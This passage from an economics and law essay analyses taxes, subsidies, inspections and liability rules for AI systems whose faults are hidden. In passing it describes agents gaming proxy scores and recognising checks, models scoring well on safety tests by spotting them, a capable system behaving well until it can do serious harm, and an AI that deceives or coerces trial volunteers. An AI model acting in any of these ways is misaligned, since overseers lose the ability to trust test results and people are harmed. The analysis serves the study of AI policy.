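A subsidy for checks would also change how much capacity firms choose to install, so this result alone doesn't justify one. Pinter notes that a subsidy would need a separate calculation, which he doesn't attempt. He also defines checks so that each one reduces the agent's incentive to chase its score. If an agent learned to recognise the checks, the firm would have given up capacity without any benefit.

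### Numbers from language models

It is unclear how much diversion there is in the real economy. For rough estimates, Pinter asked four language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to imagine 10,000 software firms over a year. He asked each model three times how strongly the agents would value a proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

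With the models' central answers, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and only one outcome is possible. At these values, the common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, so the vicious circle has little effect.

That isn't strong reassurance. The low diversion was mostly an input, because the language models supplied it themselves, and they had no measurements to go on. Some of their gloomier answers were very different. Of 36 scenarios that they proposed, two implied a common loss with a probability of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also combine values from within the range that one model considered plausible and get three possible outcomes again. He suggests that the next step is to estimate the model from data on what agents actually do with their capacity. (The figures in his other examples are his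 own illustrations and came from neither data nor language models.)

### Competition between deployers

Tsoy reaches a more hopeful result about the second force, competition between firms that use the same developer's model. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Accidents make each sale more expensive:

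cost per sale = fixed part + reducible part / (safety data)^β

More safety data shrinks the reducible part, and *β* sets how quickly. The fixed part covers ordinary production and any accident costs that remain no matter how much data the firms collect.

A firm that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It counts the whole gain and ignores the rivals' loss, so it spends more on safety than the firms would choose if they were maximising their joint profit. If *n* is the number of firms and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are, each firm's reward for cutting its accident costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

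(2 + γ(n − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five firms and *γ* = 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If *β* is 1, safety data rises with the square root of the reward, so each firm's system gets about 53% more than the joint-profit level.

Adding competitors doesn't always make AI safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five cuts the safety data behind each firm's system by about 17%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing the cost of a sale. With many firms, the effect can reverse again, because the developer's training serves all of them at once and so becomes worth more as their number grows.

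The hopeful result depends on Tsoy's assumption that only the deploying firms bear the cost of accidents. This may be reasonable for a travel agency whose chatbot embarrasses it in front of customers. But if the victims are strangers who never learn whose system harmed them, the accident costs the firm nothing, and competition gives the firm no reason to prevent it. Competition may even discourage prevention, since a firm that pays to protect strangers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The model also leaves out catastrophes, so it has no equivalent of the hidden failure in the worked example.

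Tsoy relaxes the assumption in two ways. In the first, a regulator moves part of the existing accident costs from the deployers to the developer. The developer raises its fees to match, and safety doesn't change. In the second, the developer faces new costs. These can raise safety spending, but they also make the whole business less profitable, which can lower that spending.

The other extension accounts for harm to customers that firms don't pay for. Including this harm often strengthens the case for safety training. But safety training also makes each sale cheaper, so firms sell more. If every sale carries some harm that training can't remove, total harm may go up.

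Training that removes a system's visible errors can increase the expected harm from a hidden fault. Suppose a round of training removes the visible errors, as customers wanted, and use of the system grows by 20%. If the hidden fault does harm in proportion to use, the expected harm rises from $500m to $600m a year, even though the training was worth buying.

### The price of computing power

Developers also compete with one another. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. A disaster cancels the prize and costs every developer something besides. In simplified notation,

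performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety is the odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the computing power is. The exponent *θ* describes the safety tax, the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. When *θ* is large, each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve.

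A government might hope that taxing computing power would slow the race and make it safer. Jensen and colleagues found that with identical developers a higher price raises safety only if

θ > α / β

Suppose, for example, that cheaper computing power lets a developer double both kinds of spending. Its safety is then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, the multiplier is 0.84. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of avoiding a disaster then fall to about 7.6 to 1, or from a 90% chance to 88%, so a tax that prevented the doubling would help. If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the multiplier is 1.19 and the chance rises to 91%. The tax would then do harm, because the loss of safety spending would outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

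Nobody has measured *θ* for hidden failures, and the closest available evidence could mislead a regulator. Ren and colleagues found that scores on several safety benchmarks rise with general ability, which suggests that *θ* is low or even negative and would support keeping computing power cheap. But those scores measure apparent safety, and a more capable system could score higher because it is better at recognising tests, even while its hidden faults get worse.

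In the race model, a large enough subsidy to one developer pushes the risk of disaster towards zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can stop racing. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If a more powerful system is worth more even without competitors, the winner still has a reason to favour performance over safety.

Moderate subsidies can reduce overall safety. Helping a developer that is only a little more cautious than its rival may lead the rival to neglect safety to keep up, and this can outweigh the extra safety from the cautious developer. Computing power is also hard to reserve for safety work, since the chips that run safety experiments can train a bigger model. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of values rather than proving them, and did not account for other things that developers buy, such as researchers' time.

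### A flat charge in the worked example

Pigou's remedy would be to charge the developer in the worked example $500m a year, the harm it can expect to cause annually. The advantages over waiting for a lawsuit are that nobody has to trace the harm, and that the developer pays a manageable sum each year instead of facing a $50bn bill when it has only $10bn.

But the developer's choice of fix depends on how the government levies the charge:

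| Developer's choice | Cost with no charge | With a flat $500m charge | With $500m charged only while the fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | $25m plus lost sales | $525m plus lost sales | $525m plus lost sales |
| Cosmetic fix, tracing chance still 25% | $35m | $535m | $535m |
| Cosmetic fix, tracing chance down to 10% | $20m | $520m | $520m |
| True fix | $200m | $700m | $200m |

A flat charge adds the same amount to every row, so the cosmetic fix is still $165m or $180m cheaper than the true one. The developer still buys the cosmetic fix, and the fault remains. The charge changes who pays, because the government collects an amount equal to the average harm, but it would have to save that money for a hundred years to cover one $50bn disaster.

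A flat charge also affects whether a developer sells the system at all, and it could drive out a firm that has removed the danger the charge is meant to correct for. Suppose the system earns $600m a year before any of these costs. After the charge, a developer with a cosmetic fix that leaves the tracing chance at 25% keeps $65m and stays in business, while a developer that bought the true fix loses $100m a year and has to leave. Without the charge, both would be profitable.

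Pinter's capacity charge has the same limitation. It can reduce harm by reducing how much AI capacity firms install, but it doesn't directly reward a firm whose agents divert less. The charge is therefore sensible if every system has much the same fault and nobody can fix it, but poor if some firms could fix theirs.

A charge that ends when the fault does would change the developer's decision, as the last column shows. That requires someone to tell a true fix from a cosmetic one, although not perfectly. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors recognise a cosmetic fix and *f* the chance that they wrongly fail a system with a true fix. The developer prefers the true fix if

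(d − f) × $500m > $165m

so the gap between the two rates has to exceed 33 percentage points, or 36 if the cosmetic fix also hides the evidence. Inspectors who catch half of the cosmetic fixes and wrongly fail one true fix in ten would do, with a gap of 40 points. Inspectors who look only at test scores would not, because both kinds of fix produce good scores. Then *d* and *f* are about equal, and what was meant as a charge on the fault works like a flat one.

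A higher charge can partly make up for poor inspection. If the gap is only 10 points, a charge above $1.65bn would still make the true fix cheaper on paper. But a developer that had removed its fault would face the same charge whenever inspectors wrongly found one, and many firms couldn't survive that.

### Tax credits for safety work

A government can also pay for safety through a tax credit, which reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on an approved purpose. Suppose the credit covers any spending on safety, whether or not the work removes a fault. The table assumes that the cosmetic fix leaves the tracing chance at 25%.

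| Credit rate | Developer's cost, cosmetic fix | Developer's cost, true fix | Which it buys | Cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $35m | $200m | Cosmetic | $0 |
| 50% | $30m | $100m | Cosmetic | $5m |
| 80% | $27m | $40m | Cosmetic | $8m |
| 90% | $26m | $20m | True | $180m |

If the credit rate is below about 87%, taxpayers help pay for a cosmetic fix that the developer would have bought anyway. If that fix also lowers the tracing chance to 10%, the rate has to exceed about 95% to change the developer's choice. The credit has little effect because it makes both fixes cheaper, and the expensive one needs a large price cut before the developer would choose it.

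A 90% credit could still be good value, because taxpayers would spend $180m to spare other people an expected $475m of harm. But a developer paying only ten cents of each dollar has little reason to control the cost or to be strict about what it calls safety work. Bigger models score better on many safety benchmarks, so the developer could try to claim part of the cost of training one as safety work. A credit is also worth nothing to a company that owes no tax, unless the government pays it out in cash.

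Limiting the credit to true fixes would stop taxpayers from paying for cosmetic ones, but it would hardly reduce the rate the developer needs. The credit would still have to exceed 82.5% to bring the developer's cost for the true fix below $35m after the credit. The government would also depend again on inspectors who can tell true fixes from cosmetic ones. It could just as well pay a fixed reward of more than $165m for each fault that a developer demonstrably removes. Unlike charges, however, rewards give a company less reason to avoid creating faults, because it expects to be paid for removing them.

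A tax credit may be unnecessary for faults that researchers can already measure well. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced ten such faults for roughly $1,000 each in model fees. The faults that nobody can yet measure are the ones that would need large public subsidies, and tax officials would find claims for those hardest to judge.

In Tsoy's model, the effect of a subsidy for safety training also depends on whether it goes to the deployers or the developer. As long as deployers do some training of their own, they do less when the developer does more. If each deployer wants a total of 100 units of protection and the developer supplies 30, the deployer adds 70. If a subsidy persuades the developer to supply 50, the deployer adds 50, and the total is still 100. Subsidising the deployers would raise the total. Once deployers have stopped training altogether, only a subsidy to the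 developer helps.

The case for subsidising the developer is better where its customers would pay for more safety but can't organise to do it. Imagine that extra training costs the developer $200m and is worth $30m to each of ten deployers. Together they gain $300m, so the training is worth doing. But each deployer bargains separately over its fee after the developer has spent the money, and if the developer wins half of the value from each, it gets back only $150m. A $60m subsidy, funded by a $6m tax on each deployer, would leave the developer $10m better off and each deployer $9m better off. Tsoy suggests financing part of such a subsidy through a tax on deployers. The scheme works for benefits that deployers can recognise when they bargain, but it wouldn't raise money to remove a fault that harms only third parties.

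### Publicly funded checking

Governments could fund ways of finding faults instead of paying developers to fix them. A test that exposes a hidden fault is useful to every developer, customer and regulator, but the firm that builds it would capture only a small part of that value, so most firms would rather wait for someone else to build it. Catalini and colleagues want the state to act as the investor of last resort for open benchmarks that check AI systems and for simulated practice for the human experts who do the checking. They also want it to fund interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal workings.

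Better tests make the other policies work. If a new public test widened the gap between *d* and *f* from 10 points to 50, a $500m charge that previously left the cosmetic fix cheaper would make the developer buy the true fix. The true fix would cost the developer an extra $190m and prevent $500m of expected harm, so the test would be worth building even if it cost $100m a year.

Without a charge, the same test might achieve much less. The developer, and perhaps everyone else, would learn that its system had a fault, but the developer would still expect to pay only $25m in damages. Publishing the result could be enough if the fault threatened customers, because they might pay more for a system that had passed. Markets put much less pressure on a firm whose accidents harm strangers, so in those cases the test needs to be combined with a charge or some other penalty.

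Public money spent on an open benchmark can also end up improving only appearances, because a developer can train its model on the questions, or on similar material, to raise its score. Chen and colleagues' results suggest measuring each fault in several different ways and keeping at least one of the tests secret. A public body is in a better position than a developer to keep a test secret, since it has no product to sell. However, outside researchers can't look for mistakes in a secret test.

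Catalini and colleagues also propose legal protection for systems that demonstrably make oversight easier, for instance through independent audits or the ability to undo what an agent has done. Undoing an action limits the damage whatever the cause, so this ability would be worth rewarding even in a system with a hidden fault. But the protection could also reward cosmetic fixes. For example, a tidy summary of an agent's work would seem to make oversight easier because it speeds up approval, even if it left out what went wrong.

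For some faults there may be no test to fund yet. Neither a charge nor a subsidy can then distinguish between systems, so policy can only change how much AI is used. If the harm in the worked example is proportional to use, a capacity charge that reduces use by a tenth prevents an expected $50m of harm a year. Customers also lose a tenth of the useful work, which might easily be worth more than $50m to them.

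## Liability for failures that are rarely traced

Charges and subsidies work best when somebody can judge a system before it does harm, whereas liability is decided after an accident. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even if no inspector looks at its models. But that incentive weakens when victims are less likely to find the developer, prove their case and collect the money.

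### When lawsuits work better than rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with government safety rules on four points: what firms and regulators each know about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run. Lawsuits work well when firms understand their own risks better than the government does, can pay for the damage, and expect victims to identify them. Failures that are hard to detect weaken the case for lawsuits on all four points.

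The best argument for liability is usually that developers know more than regulators about how to prevent harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He argues that nobody in government knows which steps would make an advanced AI system safe, so the law should make developers pay for harm and leave them to work out how to avoid it. The argument is less persuasive when the developer doesn't know about the fault either. Liability still gives the developer a reason to look for faults, but it may also discourage looking, because a memo showing that engineers found a fault and didn't fix it is very damaging in court.

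In the worked example, the developer has $10bn to cover $50bn of harm, and there is only a 25% chance that anyone traces the harm to it. Economists have often treated these two problems, the defendant who goes bankrupt and the defendant who escapes a suit, as one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters here because higher damages can make up for the defendants who escape, but they recover nothing more from a bankrupt one.

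Lawsuits tend to cost less to run than inspections, since courts act only after harm occurs while inspectors have to visit careful firms too. But a suit over a hidden failure would be expensive, because rival experts would argue about what a model did and why. That expense is trivial next to a $50bn loss and prohibitive for someone who lost $50 on bad financial advice. Victims therefore have little reason to sue over small losses that developers could easily cover, while the huge losses worth suing over exceed what developers can pay.

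Shavell concluded that governments should regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. But his companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), shows that neither regulation nor liability is always better, and that using both generally does more good than using one alone. Both produce the wrong level of care, regulation because regulators lack information, and liability because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay.

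### The firm that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a firm that spends *x* on care and has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *l*. Society does best if the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × l

A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than the harm can't lose more than *y*. If it is liable for every accident and doesn't mind risk, it minimises

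x + p(x) × y

A firm with $30,000 in assets can lose no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one, so it treats them the same and takes too little care. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is a power company with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A developer could release an AI system for the same reason.

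Firms can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Lenders with a secured claim on a firm's assets are paid before accident victims. If the developer in the worked example borrowed $6bn against its assets and paid the cash to its shareholders, victims could collect at most $4bn, and its expected payment would fall from $25m to $10m a year. Heavier liability makes this strategy more attractive to firms that could otherwise have paid. Minimum asset or insurance requirements, which Shavell (2005) analyses, would limit it.

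### What a court can see of a firm's care

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm with too little money to pay for all the harm it might cause may take more care under negligence than under strict liability.

Suppose a repair costs $200m and cuts the yearly chance of a $50bn disaster from 1% to 0.4%. The true fix in the worked example removes the risk altogether, which would hide the difference between the rules. This repair prevents $300m of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Assume that victims always trace the harm to the developer, which has only $25bn to pay damages. Under strict liability, the repair cuts the developer's expected payment from $250m to $100m, a saving of $150m, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence,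 the repair counts as reasonable care and eliminates the $250m expected payment, so the developer buys it.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, reverses his ranking for cases where care takes money rather than effort. One reason is that if an accident bankrupts a strictly liable firm, the money it spent on care would have gone to its victims anyway, so the expected cost of care is slightly below its full price. Most AI safety work costs money, so on this point the reply fits developers better than Shavell's model. But the discount is tiny for a rare disaster, about $2m on a $200m repair if the chance of disaster is 1%.

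The negligence rule depends on a court being able to tell whether the firm took enough care, which is hard when failures are hidden. Weil points out that a victim suing for negligence has to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. That is difficult when the whole industry doesn't know how to build a safe system. The easiest case to prove would be one where Anthropic and Google DeepMind take a standard precaution and Meta doesn't. Official guidelines would also help victims, because ignoring them is evidence of negligence.

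A developer can respond to the risk of negligence liability by doing what its competitors do, following the guidelines and keeping good records of both. Some of that work makes systems safer. But a cosmetic fix can also produce clean test results and extensive records, and a court may be unable to distinguish it from a real one. The developer can then escape negligence liability entirely, even if its system only appears safe.

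A developer with enough money to pay for all the harm in the worked example expects to pay $125m a year under strict liability if it leaves the fault in place. Under negligence, it expects to pay $25m if courts mistake the cosmetic fix for reasonable care in four cases out of five. A developer with only $10bn would expect to pay the same amount under strict liability.

Negligence suits are more likely to succeed when a developer deliberately faked a fix. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents before trial, and these may show that the engineers knew the fix was cosmetic. The documents won't help plaintiffs if the engineers believed the fix worked.

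Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether a fix is true or cosmetic, and the developer has a reason to use whatever it privately knows about the difference. But someone still has to prove that this developer's system caused the harm, and strict liability makes it more profitable to prevent that proof. If a cosmetic fix also lowers the chance that a failure is traced from 25% to 10%, the rich developer saves $75m a year in expected damages under strict liability, compared with $15m under the forgiving negligence court.

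Negligence and strict liability also treat the decision to release a system differently. A court hearing a negligence case about a car accident asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but rarely whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts in AI cases to likewise examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have built that kind of model. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay damages has to take into account the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution, and may decide that the system isn't worth releasing.

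### Multiplying the damages

Courts can make up for untraced harm by awarding more when somebody does trace it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, meaning damages on top of the victim's loss, only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The rule for the total is

damages = harm / tracing chance

If a failure has a 25% chance of being traced to its developer, the multiplier on damages is 4. The developer pays nothing for about three failures in four and four times the harm for the other, so on average it pays for the harm it causes.

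In the worked example, the true fix costs $190m more than the cosmetic one. Without the multiplier, a developer that can pay any award expects to pay $125m, so it buys the cosmetic fix. The multiplier raises its expected payment to $500m, so it buys the true fix instead. But the multiplier also raises the award to $200bn, which a developer with only enough money to cover the $50bn of harm can't pay.

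| Developer's assets | Expected payment, no multiplier | Expected payment, multiplier of 4 | Does the multiplier make it buy the true fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $25m | $25m | No |
| $50bn | $125m | $125m | No |
| $100bn | $125m | $250m | Yes |
| $200bn | $125m | $500m | Yes |

A damages multiplier can change the developer's choice only if the developer has at least $76bn. For a developer that rich, the multiplier doesn't have to be very accurate. Any multiplier above about 1.5 makes the true fix cheaper, so a court that wrongly put the chance of tracing a failure at 50% and only doubled the damages would still get the right result.

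A court would still have trouble estimating the chance that a failure is traced, because it sees only the traced cases and has no count of the others. The developer can also change that chance. If the cosmetic fix cuts it to 10% and courts keep multiplying damages by 4, hiding the evidence saves a very rich developer $300m a year. If courts notice and multiply by 10, the developer saves nothing, but the award for the same disaster rises to $500bn.

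Under a negligence rule, the multiplier must also account for developers that avoid paying because the court thought they were careful. If courts recognise the cosmetic fix as careless only 20% of the time, the developer's overall chance of paying is 5%, so the right multiplier is 20 and the award would be $1tn. With a multiplier of 4, courts would have to recognise the cosmetic fix as careless more than 38% of the time for liability to deter it.

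When losses are small and scattered, a developer can afford multiplied damages, but the right multiplier is hard to set. Suppose an AI adviser costs a million people $50 each, and one in 10,000 of them sues. Multiplying damages by 10,000 would give each of those 100 people $500,000, or $50m in total, which equals the full harm. But far more than 100 people would sue for $500,000. If 1,000 did, the developer would pay ten times the harm. Courts would have to lower the multiplier as the lawsuits arrived, and the developer could only guess in advance what the final multiplier would be.

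American law mostly doesn't work this way. Weil explains that courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, a higher bar than negligence, and that the Constitution's due process clause limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would pass. The formula needs punitive damages equal to

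(1 − tracing chance) / tracing chance

times the harm, which is 3 at a tracing chance of 25% and 9 at 10%. For anything harder to trace than that, the formula asks for more than the Court is likely to allow.

The US Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence as a reason for punitive damages and prefers to treat them as punishment for bad conduct, according to *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey, 2013). On that view, malice matters, and a developer that acted in good faith doesn't deserve to pay four times the harm just because other failures went unnoticed. Sharkey adds that punitive damages belong to state law, so state courts and legislatures have some freedom to adopt deterrence as a goal anyway.

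### Damages for near misses

A developer with $10bn can't fully pay for a $50bn disaster, whatever multiplier a court applies to the damages. In an interview with AXRP, Weil proposes collecting damages earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. The amount would depend on how much uninsurable risk the developer took and how far preventing the smaller harm would also have prevented the disaster.

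His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred suffer the side effects that had put volunteers off. They can sue in the ordinary way. But the system was not doing what its operators intended, and when they deployed it they couldn't have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way.

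The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose the fault in the worked example also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident, which does $20m of harm and which somebody always traces. The developer already expects to pay $25m of the $500m expected harm from the disaster, which leaves $475m. The court would therefore add

$475m / 10% = $4.75bn

to the damages for each small accident. The developer can pay that. Its expected payments now cover the full harm, and it buys the true fix. The proposal gets round the tracing problem and the payment problem together, because the small accident is both easy to trace and cheap enough to pay for.

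This depends on how often small accidents happen relative to the risk they have to represent. If they happened in 1% of years, the award would have to be $47.5bn, but the developer would pay only the $10bn it has. If they happened in fewer than about 1.65% of years, the true fix wouldn't be worth buying even if the developer lost everything it owns after each small accident.

The method is harder to apply to extinction risks. Weil gives the example of a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At roughly $10m per life, the figure US agencies use, the expected loss is $1bn from the first risk and $80bn from extinction, counting only people now alive. If the system were likely to produce just one small case, the award in that case would have to be $81bn. Weil says insurance policies usually cover at most about $10bn.

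Juries would have to estimate these risks, with experts on each side. Weil isn't very worried about their accuracy. A developer responds to what it expects to pay, so errors should cancel out unless juries lean consistently one way. That holds only if the developer can pay every award. If it can't, even random errors can reduce what it expects to pay. Suppose nine juries in ten award $500m and the tenth awards $43bn. The average award is $4.75bn, but a developer with $10bn pays only $1.45bn on average, so it no longer buys the true fix.

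The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a more mechanical version, in which punitive damages rise by a fixed formula with the number of warning signs from a list that were present in the accident. This would make the damages easier to predict. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and that many of the items aren't simple yes-or-no questions, so juries would use their judgement anyway. He would accept a fixed formula based on quantities that a jury could estimate, but he says nobody has found one yet.

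Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his argument, since they have ignored Polinsky and Shavell's simpler one for decades. He thinks state legislatures are more promising, because a statute could drop the malice requirement and give developers the fair warning that due process requires. Courts might still object to the ratio of punitive damages to harm, which is more than 200 to 1 in the worked example ($4.75bn on $20m). If they allowed only 9 to 1, the developer would expect to pay $20m a year for small accidents and would leave the fault unfixed.

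Liability also depends on someone suing. The victim of the Hugging Face breach decided not to claim, although the culprit was known. The breach looked much like a near miss, with modest damage and an obvious question about what might have happened.

### When the small accidents stop

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, raised a more basic objection. The proposal seems to apply to systems that are bad enough to do harm but not capable enough to get away with it. A more capable system might behave well until it could do serious damage, leaving no smaller harm to sue over.

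Weil replies that the law can work with few near misses, and in principle with none. If developers expect that a fault would probably cause a small accident first, they will try to remove the fault to avoid paying damages, and the accident never happens. He also thinks some dangerous systems would reveal themselves. A system whose only goal is the trial results may have no reason to avoid being caught afterwards, and one with larger goals may act too early and fail. Even if a particular system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure which one it has built.

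That last reply has some merit. Suppose the developer in the worked example doesn't know whether its fault would cause small accidents. If it thinks the chance is above about 35%, the expected punitive damages are enough to make it buy the true fix. If it thinks the chance is lower, for instance because it has good reason to believe the fault wouldn't cause small accidents, they aren't enough.

The cosmetic fix is a harder problem for the proposal, because for $10m a year it might stop the small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. The developer would then avoid both the $475m in expected punitive damages and the extra $190m cost of the true fix. Weil's damages would make the cosmetic fix far more valuable to the developer than it would be without them. He acknowledges the danger that firms will "iron out all the practically compensable cases" without reducing the catastrophic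 risk.

His requirement that preventing the small harm should also prevent the large one is meant to limit this, but whether it does depends on which fix the developer chooses. After an accident, a court could assess what a sensible repair would have achieved. But if the developer has already made a cosmetic fix that prevents only the small harm, there is no accident for a court to examine.

How much this matters depends on the fault. The methods Chen and colleagues tested also improved results on a hidden benchmark, so work aimed at small accidents may sometimes reduce the risk of disaster too. Where it doesn't, Weil's proposal would leave fewer small accidents on record and make a disaster harder to foresee. Weil accepts that governments will need other tools if near misses are unlikely.

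### The developer or the operator

So far the developer has been the only defendant. Many AI accidents also involve someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who relied on the system's output and could have checked it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines whether the developer or the user should pay when the output is a hallucination, a plausible but false answer.

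In their model, an expert (the operator) chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client. The AI system recommends one of them. Its accuracy is the chance that the recommendation rests on sound information. Otherwise the recommendation is a hallucination, no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to raise the accuracy, but nobody else can see whether it has. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some hallucinations.

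If the operator is liable for all the harm, it chooses and checks exactly as carefully as society would want. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because operators won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see and the developer owes no damages if it doesn't make one. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may stop checking because the developer will pay for the harm.

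The table uses the figures from one of De Chiara and colleagues' examples, with two starting levels of accuracy. The values follow from their equations and are in arbitrary units.

| | Starting accuracy 50% | Starting accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator liable: final accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Operator liable: does the operator check? | Yes | Yes |
| Operator liable: value to society | 1.12 | 1.74 |
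| Developer liable: final accuracy | 63% | 80% |
| Developer liable: does the operator check? | No | No |
| Developer liable: value to society | 0.99 | 1.78 |

De Chiara and colleagues prove that holding an AI system's operator liable can work better than holding its developer liable only if it makes the operator check the system. They also prove that developer liability always works better above some level of accuracy. With a less accurate system, checking can be worth more than the developer's improvements, and the operator should then be liable. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

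The case for developer liability is even stronger when failures are hidden. In the example, the operator catches 80% of hallucinations when it checks. If it caught fewer than about 11%, checking would cost more than it was worth, and operator liability would lose its only advantage. A doctor may notice that an AI system has invented a study, but she has almost no chance of noticing a fault that the developer's own tests missed.

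However, De Chiara and colleagues assume that victims can always trace the harm and that whoever is liable can pay. If victims traced only a quarter of the harm, the developer's reward for each extra point of accuracy would also fall to a quarter. The paper cites Hay and Spier as suggesting that when users can't afford to pay, manufacturers may have to cover the shortfall. If the user were a small clinic and the developer had $10bn, the developer would again be the one to cover it, though it could pay only part of the remaining harm.

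When the developer is liable, better checking by operators can also reduce its incentive to improve the system. If the operator catches 80% of the errors, an improvement saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if the operator caught none. De Chiara and colleagues show that this can leave the system less accurate than it should be.

Liability can also depend on whether the operator checked the AI's recommendation, with the developer paying if it did and the operator paying if it didn't. This encourages checking, sometimes too much of it. However, if the court can verify that the operator checked but not what it found, an operator that cares little about its reputation may find that the recommendation is worthless and follow it anyway, since the developer will now pay for the harm. Splitting the damages avoids making one party pay for everything, but the more the operator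 pays, the less reason the developer has to invest in safety.

None of this would be needed if operators could see how accurate the system was. They would pay more for a more accurate one, the developer would invest in accuracy to earn the higher price, and holding only the operator liable would give the best possible result.

### The law at the end of 2026

American law leaves most of these questions to state courts, which apply rules much older than AI. Anyone harmed by a developer's carelessness can sue for negligence, but faces the difficulties of proof that Weil describes. He expects product liability to work much the same way, although it sounds stricter. A victim who claims that an AI system was defectively designed generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is impossible if no safe design exists yet.

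Product liability also applies only to things sold by a commercial seller, and lawyers still argue about whether an AI service counts as a product. It does not cover an internal experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Customers put the least pressure on developers over harm that experiments cause to strangers, and the victims of that harm also have fewer ways to sue.

The strictest existing rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It makes the person responsible pay for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil thinks training and deploying some advanced AI systems should qualify, and that courts could decide this without changing the law much. He doesn't expect them to do so by default, since they have not treated writing software as abnormally dangerous.

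Contracts can shift losses from developers to customers before any court is involved. Software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees the customer has recently paid. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' payments for the service, whichever was greater. Such a cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to the contract, so they can still sue the developer.

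A contract that caps a developer's liability to its customer can indirectly affect how losses are shared when the victim is outside the contract. In many American states, a victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the companies responsible, which then asks the others for their share. Suppose a victim collects $100m from a hospital that used a faulty AI system. If the hospital's contract caps all its claims against the developer at the amount of its fees, $2m, the hospital may have to bear the other $98m, even though only the developer could have removed the fault.

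Some contracts instead place liability on the developer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if anyone sued them for copyright infringement over the output of its AI tools. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can win customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, because it will pay for its own failures. A developer could offer the same protection against hidden failures. This would be a more convincing sign of quality than a test score, provided the developer had the money to honour the promise.

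US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers who publish certain technical documents from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems. De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning implies that the RISE Act would encourage doctors to check the systems' output and discourage developers from making improvements that the documents don't show.

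Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove everything else, including whose system it was.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software and AI systems as products, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the producer was careless. A producer can't use a contract to escape liability to people its product injures.

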